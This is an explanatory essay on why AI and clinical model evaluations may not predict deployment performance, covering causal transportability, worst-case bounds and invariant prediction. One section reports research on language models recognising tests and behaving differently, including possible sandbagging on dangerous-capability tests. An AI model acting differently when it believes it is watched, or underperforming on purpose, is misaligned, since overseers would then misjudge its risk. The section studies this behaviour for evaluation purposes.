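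Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Results varied greatly between hospitals, and the meta-analysis attributes 99.7% of the variation to real differences rather than chance. However, with cohorts this large, even modest differences would give a figure close to 100%.

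Hospitals' testing habits could be a hidden confounder here. If doctors at one hospital order blood tests as soon as they suspect sepsis, the model has more information there, and the hospital also records more diagnoses. But patient mix alone can change an AUROC, and so can the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. It also notes that many researchers score each patient once rather than every prediction, although the model updates its prediction many times during a stay. A pooled AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations.

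Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and many alerts were false alarms, so the study recommends that each hospital check the model on its own patients.

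### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer choosing between systems may not need an accurate failure rate if the test ranks them correctly. Researchers measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers then ran a hidden evaluation. For planning tasks, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams correlated at 0.69. For carrying out tasks, the correlation among 13 teams was −0.13, but its confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the two rankings could moderately agree or be substantially reversed. The paper also cites an analysis of six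 agent benchmarks, in which correlations between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

Teams may have tuned their agents to the public leaderboard, which would make the public and hidden rankings differ even without a confounder. Ties also make the rankings harder to compare, since the 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores. The hidden evaluation was itself a test, so even perfect agreement between the rankings wouldn't show how the agents perform in a factory.

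Test scores can also be far off as forecasts even when they rank systems correctly. Average planning scores fell by 11.3 points in the hidden evaluation, although the rankings mostly agreed. If customers leave out key facts and this hurts every assistant equally, the best assistant on the test will still be the best in use, but every published failure rate will be too low.

### Splitting a performance drop into two causes

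With some scored cases from deployment, an evaluator can use the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) to work out how much of the gap between test and deployment results comes from visible inputs. The method compares $r_P(x)$, the average loss on test cases with input $x$, with $r_Q(x)$, the average loss on deployment cases with the same input. This comparison shows whether the same kind of case has become harder.

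This comparison only makes sense for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

$$S(x) \propto \frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

An input that never occurs in the test, or never occurs in deployment, gets no weight. The total change in risk is then

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P(X)]}_{\text{inputs: test to shared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q(X)-r_P(X)]}_{\text{outcome given input}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q(X)]}_{\text{inputs: shared to deployment}}$$

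The formula splits the gap between test and deployment into three steps. The first changes the mix of inputs from $P$ to $S$, the second replaces test losses with deployment losses while keeping the mix at $S$, and the third changes the mix from $S$ to $Q$. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the three parts always add up to the whole gap.

When the inputs have many features, Cai and colleagues get the weights from a classifier that predicts whether each case came from the test or deployment data, as in importance weighting. With equal numbers of cases from each source, they weight each case by the estimated probability that it came from the other source. Cases that the classifier can place with confidence therefore get little weight.

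In the running example, the shared distribution has 69.1% short queries and 30.9% long ones. Suppose the company now scores enough queries from each deployment to know the failure rates. The assistant fails on 16.7% of short queries and 47.5% of long ones in deployment A, and on 8.5% and 15.0% in deployment B. In the test, it failed on 6.8% of short queries and 22.5% of long ones. The formula gives the following split, in percentage points.

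| Part of the gap | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: test to shared | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Outcome given query length | +14.5 | −1.2 |
| Inputs: shared to deployment | +2.8 | +0.6 |
| Total change in failure rate | +18.4 | +0.5 |

The two deployments' logs looked the same, but their scored queries differ. In A, most of the increase in failure rate, 14.5 points, comes from queries of the same length becoming harder. In B, the change in query length added 1.7 points, but changes in difficulty removed 1.2, because long queries became much easier while short ones became only slightly harder. The 14.5 points for A are slightly less than the 15.9 that reweighting missed, because the decomposition compares failure rates on the shared mix of queries, whereas reweighting uses the deployment mix.

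#### Why the split can't identify the hidden variable

The 14.5 points could have many causes, because the formula contains only the inputs, the losses and the two distributions. In the example, more customers leave out the key fact. But the decomposition would be identical if customers had written the same kinds of queries as in the test and the failure rates had risen to 16.7% and 47.5% because the company changed its products without updating the assistant's documentation. The company would need to ask customers for the missing fact in the first case and update its documentation in the second.

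Using US census data from which they had deliberately removed education, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and then used it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and their method attributed a substantial part of the fall to a change in how the remaining inputs related to employment. An analyst would still have to work out that education was missing, perhaps from knowing that people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When Cai and colleagues put education back and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

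The method can test such a guess because it works with any recorded variable in place of $X$. The company could check a sample of queries from the test and from deployment A for missing facts, then repeat the calculation with query length and the missing fact together. If the guess is right, the outcome part would fall to zero and the input parts would account for all 18.4 points. This result would be good evidence for the guess, but a different variable that usually occurs alongside missing facts might produce it too.

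Attribution is also unreliable for inputs that do not appear in both the test and deployment. If deployment included voice messages and the test did not, all the assistant's failures on them would count as an input effect. Nobody could tell whether voice messages had always been hard for the assistant or became hard because of something else about the new users.

Removing visible differences between two populations can increase the hidden ones. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a training method that makes a model rely on features that look alike in both populations. On satellite images from different years and regions, DANN reduced the performance loss due to changed features. But the relationship between those features and the correct label became less stable, and the model did no better on new images than an ordinarily trained one.

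### When the test itself is the hidden variable

All these comparisons assume that a system responds in the same way to a given case in a test and in use. That assumption fails if a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to match. Let $T=1$ if the model treats a case as a test and $T=0$ if it treats it as real. For an input $x$, the deployment risk is

$$r_Q(x) = L(x,1)\,Q(T{=}1\mid x) + L(x,0)\,Q(T{=}0\mid x)$$

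where $L(x,t)$ is the expected loss when the model holds belief $t$. If the model treats every test case as a test, overlap fails. The evaluation then measures only $L(x,1)$, and reweighting has no cases with $T=0$ to count more heavily.

The misbehaviour rate in deployment can therefore be very uncertain. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests, and it classifies 5% of real cases as tests. Its misbehaviour rate in deployment is $0.05 \times 1\%$ plus 95% of the unknown rate in cases it classifies as real. Without a further assumption, the total could be anything from 0.05% to 95.05%.

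#### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose or to assess the model. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

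The measurement was itself confounded, because the real-use transcripts contained answers from several models, and which model answered explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. If a benchmark drew its real-use transcripts from one model and its test transcripts from another, a judge could therefore raise its score by recognising a writing style. Regenerating the last few messages with a different model didn't remove the effect, so Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the same model family as the judge.

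Asking a model whether it is being tested gives something close to an upper bound on its awareness, assuming it answers honestly, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. Evaluators get a lower bound by counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developer intended. The rate can change quickly during training. In one experimental run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, it rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

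A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the transcripts in which it doesn't mention a test may not show how it behaves when it thinks a case is real, and overlap may not hold. Those cases may also be easier or more ordinary than the others, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of awareness.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test affects a model's score only if $L(x,1)$ and $L(x,0)$ differ. OpenAI has stated that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to weaken or strengthen its awareness of being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed.

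A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test score is a conservative estimate of risk.

Safety training can also change a model's awareness of being tested as a side effect. OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the models then took far fewer of them in tests. It cautioned that greater awareness of being tested may have confounded the result. If training makes a model both better behaved and better at spotting tests, both changes improve its test score, but only the first improves its behaviour in deployment. To address this, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that explicitly restricts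 a safety claim when a model behaves differently in tests and in use.

### Evaluations built from real use

Developers can try to restore overlap by making tests resemble deployment. They can check whether this worked by measuring how often a model mentions being tested in each setting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model called Beam did so at similar rates in safety evaluations and deployment traffic, except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The rate was higher in those tests, but this is hard to interpret because a model may reasonably remark on such an attempt.

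A model may suspect that it is being tested because of the task or because of the environment, such as an odd file layout. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates these causes by taking tasks that staff had given a coding assistant in real work and running them inside the evaluation software. If the tasks are the same in both settings, any suspicion they cause should also occur in deployment, so the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by the environment would occur only in the test.

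In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) built a much larger evaluation from real conversations at OpenAI. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

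Replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations were. A GPT-5.2 detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Li and colleagues found a less clear separation between tests and real use, perhaps because their real-use data included many coding sessions and came from public sources.

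The detector has the same function as the classifier in Cai and colleagues' decomposition. If it can correctly classify nearly every case as coming from the traditional tests or from real use, the two overlap very little when compared by their full text. An evaluator who records only the topic and length of each prompt would see plenty of overlap and might reweight the results with too much confidence.

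#### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts on the same categories. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most convincing because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results, although they had updated their software after the model's release.

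The improvement was less clear over a very simple forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, that forecast worked about as well on average. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. It also made one very large error, on how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

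Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by changed conversations from errors caused by the simulated environment, which parallels the split between inputs and outcomes. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users and from users of the earlier GPT-5.2, then compared the results. To measure the effect of the environment, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users' conversations with its real replies. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live service in ways that mattered. This would mean that a variable outside the conversation changed the outcome for the same conversation.

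Realistic replays are harder to build for agents that use tools, because the replay has to recreate files, websites and the results of earlier actions. In an experiment with internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the simulator received the original session, the code and other records, close to the 50% expected if that model could not tell the two apart.

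#### What real conversations carry with them

Replay has an important advantage when a confounder is hidden, because the company wouldn't need to name, record or reweight it. In the running example, half of the queries from deployment A lack the key fact, so about half of a random sample of those queries would lack it too, even if nobody knew that the fact mattered.

Replay would still depend on scoring the new assistant's answers correctly. OpenAI's graders could usually judge misbehaviour from the conversation and the model's reasoning, but a support answer can look good and be wrong for the customer's version of the product. A grader who sees only the conversation could not detect that error. Replay would then include the right mix of hidden cases but miss many of the failures.

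Past users may also differ from future ones. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so their forecasts apply best to the remaining ChatGPT users. They also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that researchers can use without access to a company's logs. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Either source can miss rare failures, because a problem that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

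## Deriving deployment risk from a causal graph

Deployments A and B produced the same logs but different failure rates, because more users left out the key fact in A, while a new interface made everyone's queries longer in B. Neither the test data nor the logs show which change took place, but the company may know. Selection diagrams let an evaluator write down such knowledge and work out whether it is enough to calculate the deployment risk.

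### Marking what may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from a causal graph that holds in both populations. They add a selection node $S$, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism (its equation and the distribution of its unobserved causes) might differ between the two. If a variable has no arrow from $S$, the analyst is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations. If $S$ points at every variable, the populations may have nothing in common and no result carries over.

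In the simplest useful diagram, $S \to X \to Y$, only the mix of inputs may change, and no hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$. As before, the deployment risk averages the expected loss over the inputs:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{x} Q(x)\sum_y \ell(f(x),y)\,Q(y\mid x)$$

In this diagram the only path from $S$ to $Y$ runs through $X$, so for a given $X$ the outcome has the same distribution in both populations, and $Q(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x)$. Substituting gives

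$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\sum_y \ell(f(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The evaluator can get $Q(x)$ from the deployment logs and the other terms from the scored test cases. An expression like this is called a transport formula. This one is importance weighting again, so an evaluator who reweights a test score is assuming the diagram $S \to X \to Y$.

Other diagrams give other formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If age affects how people respond to the treatment, the analyst should reweight the results for each age group by New York's age distribution. Now suppose neither city recorded age, only language skill, which tends to vary with age but has no effect on the response. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same ages but learn the language younger, but not if they are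 older. The recorded data can be the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know why language skills differ before choosing a formula.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives an algorithm that returns a transport formula for a causal effect whenever such a formula exists. It also proves that no formula exists exactly when the causal diagram contains a certain structure.

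### Why the formula fails with a hidden common cause

In the running example, let $Y$ record whether the assistant fails. The missing fact, $U$, affects both query length $X$ and failure, and the graph has the arrows $U \to X$, $U \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. In deployment A the share of users who omit the fact has changed, so $S$ points at $U$. The path $S \to U \to Y$ doesn't pass through $X$, so the outcome still depends on the population even when we know the query's length. We therefore can't replace $Q(y\mid x)$ with $P(y\mid x)$.

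In deployment B, $S$ points only at query length, but the formula still fails because of the path $S \to X \leftarrow U \to Y$. Knowing $X$ usually blocks a path through it, but it opens this one because two arrows meet at $X$, which makes $S$ and $U informative about each other once $X$ is known. In the test, 25% of long queries lacked the key fact, compared with 10% of all queries. With the larger text box, only 10% of long queries lack it, so length no longer helps predict whether the fact is missing. A hidden confounder can therefore make a forecast wrong even when its own distribution hasn't changed.

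When analysts replace $U$ in the graph with a two-headed arrow, they have to mark a change in $U$ on both of the variables it affects. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, do this for a heart-disease example in which unrecorded diet and exercise affect both blood pressure and the use of a diabetes drug. If diet and exercise differ between Houston and Boston, selection nodes point at both blood pressure and drug use.

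A quantity is transportable if every model that fits the diagram and the available data gives the same value for it. If the company can't rule out either kind of change, its diagram has arrows from $S$ to both $U$ and $X$. Deployments A and B both fit that diagram and the data, and their failure rates are 29.0% and 11.1%, so the risk is not transportable.

An experiment would help in B. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a selection node pointing only at the treatment doesn't change a causal effect measured by randomisation. If the company padded or shortened its test queries at random, without adding or removing facts, it would find failure rates of 8.5% for short queries and 15.0% for long ones. Weighting these by how often each length appears in the logs gives 11.1%, the true rate in B, where length no longer depends on whether the fact is missing. The experiment would also predict 11.1% for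 A, which is 17.9 points too low.

### The worst case that fits the diagram

If no formula exists, the evaluator can still ask how bad the risk could be. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, define this as the highest deployment risk over all causal models that reproduce the data from every test environment and agree with the selection diagram:

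$$\bar R(f) = \max_{\mathcal{M}} \; R_{Q_{\mathcal M}}(f) \quad \text{subject to the data and the diagram}$$

Here $Q_{\mathcal M}$ is the deployment distribution that model $\mathcal M$ implies. The result depends heavily on which mechanisms the diagram allows to change, as one of their examples shows. A yes-or-no label depends on ten observed causes and on a hidden coin that flips the label in 20% of cases. A variable $W$ records the coin almost perfectly in two test environments but is pure noise in deployment. Another variable, $Z$, is an effect of the label. It copies the label in 90% of cases and $W$ in the rest, everywhere. Three classifiers have these error rates:

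| Classifier uses | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that did best in testing is no better than guessing in deployment, because it relied on $W$ to infer the coin's outcome. The classifier that uses only the label's causes performs equally well in both settings, but it has no information about the coin and is wrong whenever the coin flips the label. The best classifier for deployment uses $Z$ and none of the label's causes. It works because the mechanism that generates $Z$ stays the same. Relying only on causes would have lowered deployment accuracy by 16 percentage points here.

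#### Reducing all hidden variables to a few types

When variables take finitely many values, canonical models make it manageable to search over all causal models, even though a hidden variable could take any form. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are both binary. Whatever the hidden causes are, in any single case they determine the value of $X$ and how $Y$ would respond to each value of $X$. $Y$ can respond in four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as $X$, or the opposite of $X$. Combined with the two values of $X$, these responses give eight types of case, and a canonical model lists the share of cases that belong to each type. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that searching over canonical models gives the same bound as searching over all causal models, so the bound is tight.

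Write $r_X$ for the type that determines $X$ and $r_Y$ for the response type of $Y$. The shares have to satisfy two kinds of equality:

- In each test environment, they must reproduce the observed frequencies of $X$ and $Y$.
- If an environment and the deployment share the mechanism of $Y$, the total share of each response type $r_Y$ must be equal in both. The same holds for $r_X$ and the mechanism of $X$.

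In this two-variable case the risk and all the constraints are linear in the shares, so a standard linear programme finds the maximum.

For the support assistant, the four types are queries that fail at both lengths, at neither, only when long, or only when short. Suppose the company is confident that only the mechanism of query length has changed, as in deployment B. The shares of the four types then stay as they were in the test. Short failures made up 5.2% of the test and long queries 24%, so at most 29.2% of all queries can be of a type that fails when short. In the deployment logs, 60% of queries are short and 40% are long. In the worst case, every long query fails, as do short queries amounting to 29.2% of the total, giving a failure rate of 69.2%. In the best case, nothing fails. The true rate of 11.1% lies inside this range, but the range is too wide to rule out most of the failure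 rates the company might have feared.

Pearl and Bareinboim mention that assuming a relationship goes in only one direction can allow further conclusions. If the company also assumes that making a query longer never turns a failure into a success, the range narrows to between 5.2% and 50.6%. But if the share of users who omit the fact may have changed too, as in deployment A, the diagram marks both variables and the range is 0% to 100%. The test might have contained a few users whom the assistant nearly always fails, and they might now make up nearly all of its users.

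#### The bow model

Two test environments can each supply a different mechanism. In what Jalaldoust and colleagues call the bow model, $X$ affects $Y$ and a hidden variable affects both. The deployment shares the mechanism of $Y$ with environment 1 and the mechanism of $X$ with environment 2. A classifier that predicts the opposite of $X$ is wrong in 9.5% of cases in environment 1 and about 5.5% in environment 2. The linear programme for its worst case is

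$$\max\; Q(Y = X) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(r_Y)=P_1(r_Y),\;\; Q(r_X)=P_2(r_X)$$

with the further condition that the models for the two environments reproduce $P_1(x,y)$ and $P_2(x,y)$.

The equations for the example imply that environment 1 has $X=1, Y=0$ in 72.25% of cases, $X=0, Y=1$ in 18.25%, and equal values in the remaining 9.5%. One explanation is that these are, respectively, cases where $Y$ is always 0, always 1 and the same as $X$. Environment 2 has $X=1$ in 14% of cases. The constraints fix both sets of totals but not how they combine, so the following deployment satisfies all of them:

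| Response of $Y$ | $X=0$ in deployment | $X=1$ in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 72.25% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 4.25% | 14% |
| Same as $X$ | 9.5% | 0% |

The classifier is right only in the 4.25% of cases where $X=0$ and $Y=1$, so its error rate is 95.75%. Good results in two environments that each share a mechanism with deployment did not rule out near-total failure. The hidden variable links $X$ and $Y$ in each environment, but the separate totals for $X$ and $Y$ don't determine that link.

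### Searching with neural networks

The number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables and values, so Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a version with neural causal models. These have one small network per variable, which takes the variable's causes and random noise as inputs. Variables with a hidden common cause receive the same noise. If two environments share a mechanism, its network has the same weights in both. The method fits the networks to the test data and then adjusts the remaining free weights to make the deployment risk as high as possible.

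The Neural-TR algorithm first splits the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden causes. If some test environment shares every mechanism in a group with deployment, the algorithm learns that group directly from the environment's data. It then searches for the worst case by varying only the other groups.

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) trains a classifier rather than evaluating one. It finds the worst deployment for the current classifier, generates data from that deployment, and retrains the classifier to minimise its highest error over all the data sets generated so far. It repeats these steps until a new worst case is hardly worse than the ones already collected. If the variables are discrete, there is enough data, and the search always finds the true maximum, CRO returns a classifier whose worst-case risk is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible.

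In the experiment with three classifiers, Neural-TR estimated a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier using $W$. CRO learned to use $Z$ alone, with a reported worst-case error of 5%. In the bow model, CRO learned to predict the opposite of $X$, with a reported worst-case error of 18%.

The last figure is far below the 95.75% that the printed constraints allow, and the others look too low as well. The diagram permits a deployment in which $W$ is always the reverse of the coin, so the classifier that uses $W$ is always wrong. If the ten causes are also all 0, the classifier that uses $Z$ is wrong in 10% of cases. One reason for the low figures may be that a gradient search can stop before it reaches the maximum. Underestimating the maximum is the dangerous error for a safety guarantee, because the true risk can then exceed the reported ceiling. When the variables are few and discrete,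 solving the linear programme exactly avoids this problem.

#### Coloured digits

The largest experiment uses Colored MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The classifier has to tell whether a digit is at least five, and the digits are red or green. Red went with the larger digits 90% of the time in one test environment and 80% in the other. In deployment, the rule for choosing colours may change. Writing $C$ for colour, the diagram gives

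$$R_Q(f) = \sum_y P(y)\sum_c Q(c\mid y)\;\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Y=y, C=c]$$

Only $Q(c\mid y)$, the share of each colour within each class, is unknown. In the worst case, therefore, every digit in a class has the colour on which the classifier does worst for that class.

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 95% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the highest error across the test environments | 90% |
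| Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same best classifier in each environment | 65% |
| Greyscale images only | 25% |
| CRO | about 25% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the first three classifiers do worse than guessing in their worst case. CRO's first trained classifier relied on colour. After the algorithm generated data with the colours reversed, the next classifier learned to ignore colour. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair to the other training methods, since only CRO received the diagram. Someone who knows that colour is unreliable could remove it instead, as the greyscale result shows.

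In a simulated medical example, unrecorded diet and exercise affected both blood pressure and Alzheimer's disease, and the mechanism that determined blood pressure changed at a new hospital. Predictors that used blood pressure fell to chance level in the worst case, while one that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

### Where the graph comes from

All these calculations start from a causal graph that the investigator has to draw. According to *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016), the graph must be valid in both populations. It must include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between them, and every path from the population to the outcome that the investigator can't rule out. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that knowing which mechanisms stay the same is more demanding than knowing the graph of one population.

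Omitting an arrow can produce a wrong estimate with no warning. If the company overlooks the missing facts and draws $S \to X \to Y$, the transport formula gives 13.1% for deployment A, when the true rate is 29.0%. Adding an unnecessary arrow is safer but makes the answer less precise. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) compared bounds on a causal effect under a correct graph and under graphs with extra arrows. The correct graph gave a range of 0.01 to 0.41. One extra arrow widened it to between −0.23 and 0.59, and two widened it to between −0.35 and 0.67. The wider ranges still contained the correct graph's range, but they no longer showed whether the effect was positive or negative. An analyst who draws every arrow that might exist may therefore get a valid bound that is too wide to be useful.

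#### Text and agent transcripts

It's hard even to identify the variables in a causal graph for a language model. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a graph restricts their method to a narrow class of problems, and that text and images are difficult to reason about causally. In the digits experiment, they treated the whole image as one variable and gave its colour a separate node, which worked because they had added the colours themselves.

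*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) treats each position in a sequence as a variable and allows a mechanism learned at one position to reappear at another. A system that has learned subtraction, maximum and minimum from separate positions could, for example, combine them to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If nobody knows the graph, a small set of labelled cases from deployment can help choose between candidate combinations. But the main results assume no unobserved confounders, so they don't solve the problem of the missing key fact.

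An evaluator could instead draw a graph of a few coarse variables, such as the user's expertise, the length of the request, the tools available and whether the task succeeded. This is feasible for a support assistant with a narrow job. But when an agent takes hundreds of steps, each action changes what it sees next, and a short list of summary variables will probably leave out something that affects both the request and the result. The full transcript might have revealed this confounder.

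#### Limiting how far a mechanism can move

The bounds are so wide partly because a marked mechanism can change without limit. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) combines bounds from several environments and keeps the tightest, but the trivial limit remains where no environment supplies a usable formula. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) also ask the analyst to specify how far each marked mechanism may move. They then derive an interval for the quantity of interest that holds for every deployment within that distance, even if no transport formula exists or there is no deployment data.

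In tests by Jalaldoust and colleagues on simulated data and one ecological data set, the intervals contained the true value when the allowed distance was as large as the actual shift. If an analyst sets the distance too low, the interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be informative, but also specifying the direction of the shift made it several times narrower. The practical algorithm assumes that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise. They also cite concurrent work that bounds the worst-case risk in linear models when experts can say how large the shifts are.

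### The reply that everyone assumes a graph

Defenders of selection diagrams answer that evaluators who don't draw a graph still rely on one. Reweighting a score by query length assumes $S \to X \to Y$ with no hidden common cause. Using an unadjusted benchmark score as a forecast usually assumes that nothing relevant differs between evaluation and deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. They add that unmeasured confounders and uncertainty about the graph affect every causal analysis, whether or not anyone formalises them.

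Deployments A and B show that any single forecast from test data and logs must rest on an assumption about what changed. The causal diagram makes that assumption visible, so a colleague can ask why there is no arrow from $S$ to the users' knowledge of the product. A colleague given only the 13.1% forecast would not see the assumption and so could not question it.

Some methods assess deployment risk without a causal graph. A company that scores a random sample of real queries can estimate its system's failure rate without knowing why the rate changed. Worst-case methods such as distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead assume that the deployment distribution lies within a stated distance of the test distribution. Jalaldoust and colleagues object that two populations can share most of their mechanisms and still have very different distributions, in which case a limit on distance would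 exclude the real deployment. Which assumption is safer depends on whether the evaluator knows more about the mechanisms or about the size of the shift. A company that adds a text box to its support assistant may well know the mechanism, but it's doubtful that anyone knows the mechanisms or the size of the shift for a general chatbot released to the public.

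## Learning what stays stable from several environments

A company that can't draw a reliable causal graph may still have test results from more than one site. If a relationship holds at several sites that differ a lot, it may well hold at the next one. If it changes between sites, the pattern of change can help the analyst extrapolate. The analyst can therefore learn from the data some of what they would otherwise have to specify with selection nodes.

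In the running example, suppose the company tests its assistant at a second site, where 20% of queries lack the key fact instead of 10%. Everything else works as before.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries lacking the key fact | 10% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Long queries | 24% | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Failures on short queries | 6.8% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.5% |
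| Failures on long queries | 22.5% | 31.4% | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| All failures | 10.6% | 15.2% | 29.0% | 11.1% |

The company never sees the first row, and for the deployments it sees only the share of long queries. But it can now check its reweighting method. Reweighting the results from site 1 to match the query lengths at site 2 predicts a failure rate of 11.2%, but the measured rate is 15.2%. Queries of the same length are harder at site 2, so the company knows covariate shift doesn't describe the difference between its two sites.

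### Searching for a relationship that holds everywhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of direct causes. If we know all the direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of the outcome given those causes stays the same when something disturbs other parts of the system. Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that some set $S^*$ of the inputs has this property in every environment $e$. In the linear version,

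$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\beta^* + \varepsilon^e$$

where only the inputs in $S^*$ have non-zero coefficients. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the inputs in $S^*$.

The method tests whether the outcome depends on each subset of the inputs in the same way in all environments. It then reports the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. In one gene-knockout data set, one gene's activity varied more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty subset failed. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed.

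If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set $S^*$ passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever $S^*$ passes, it contains every reported input. The method therefore has at most a 5% chance of reporting any false cause, however many environments there are. With only one environment, the empty subset passes and the method reports no causes.

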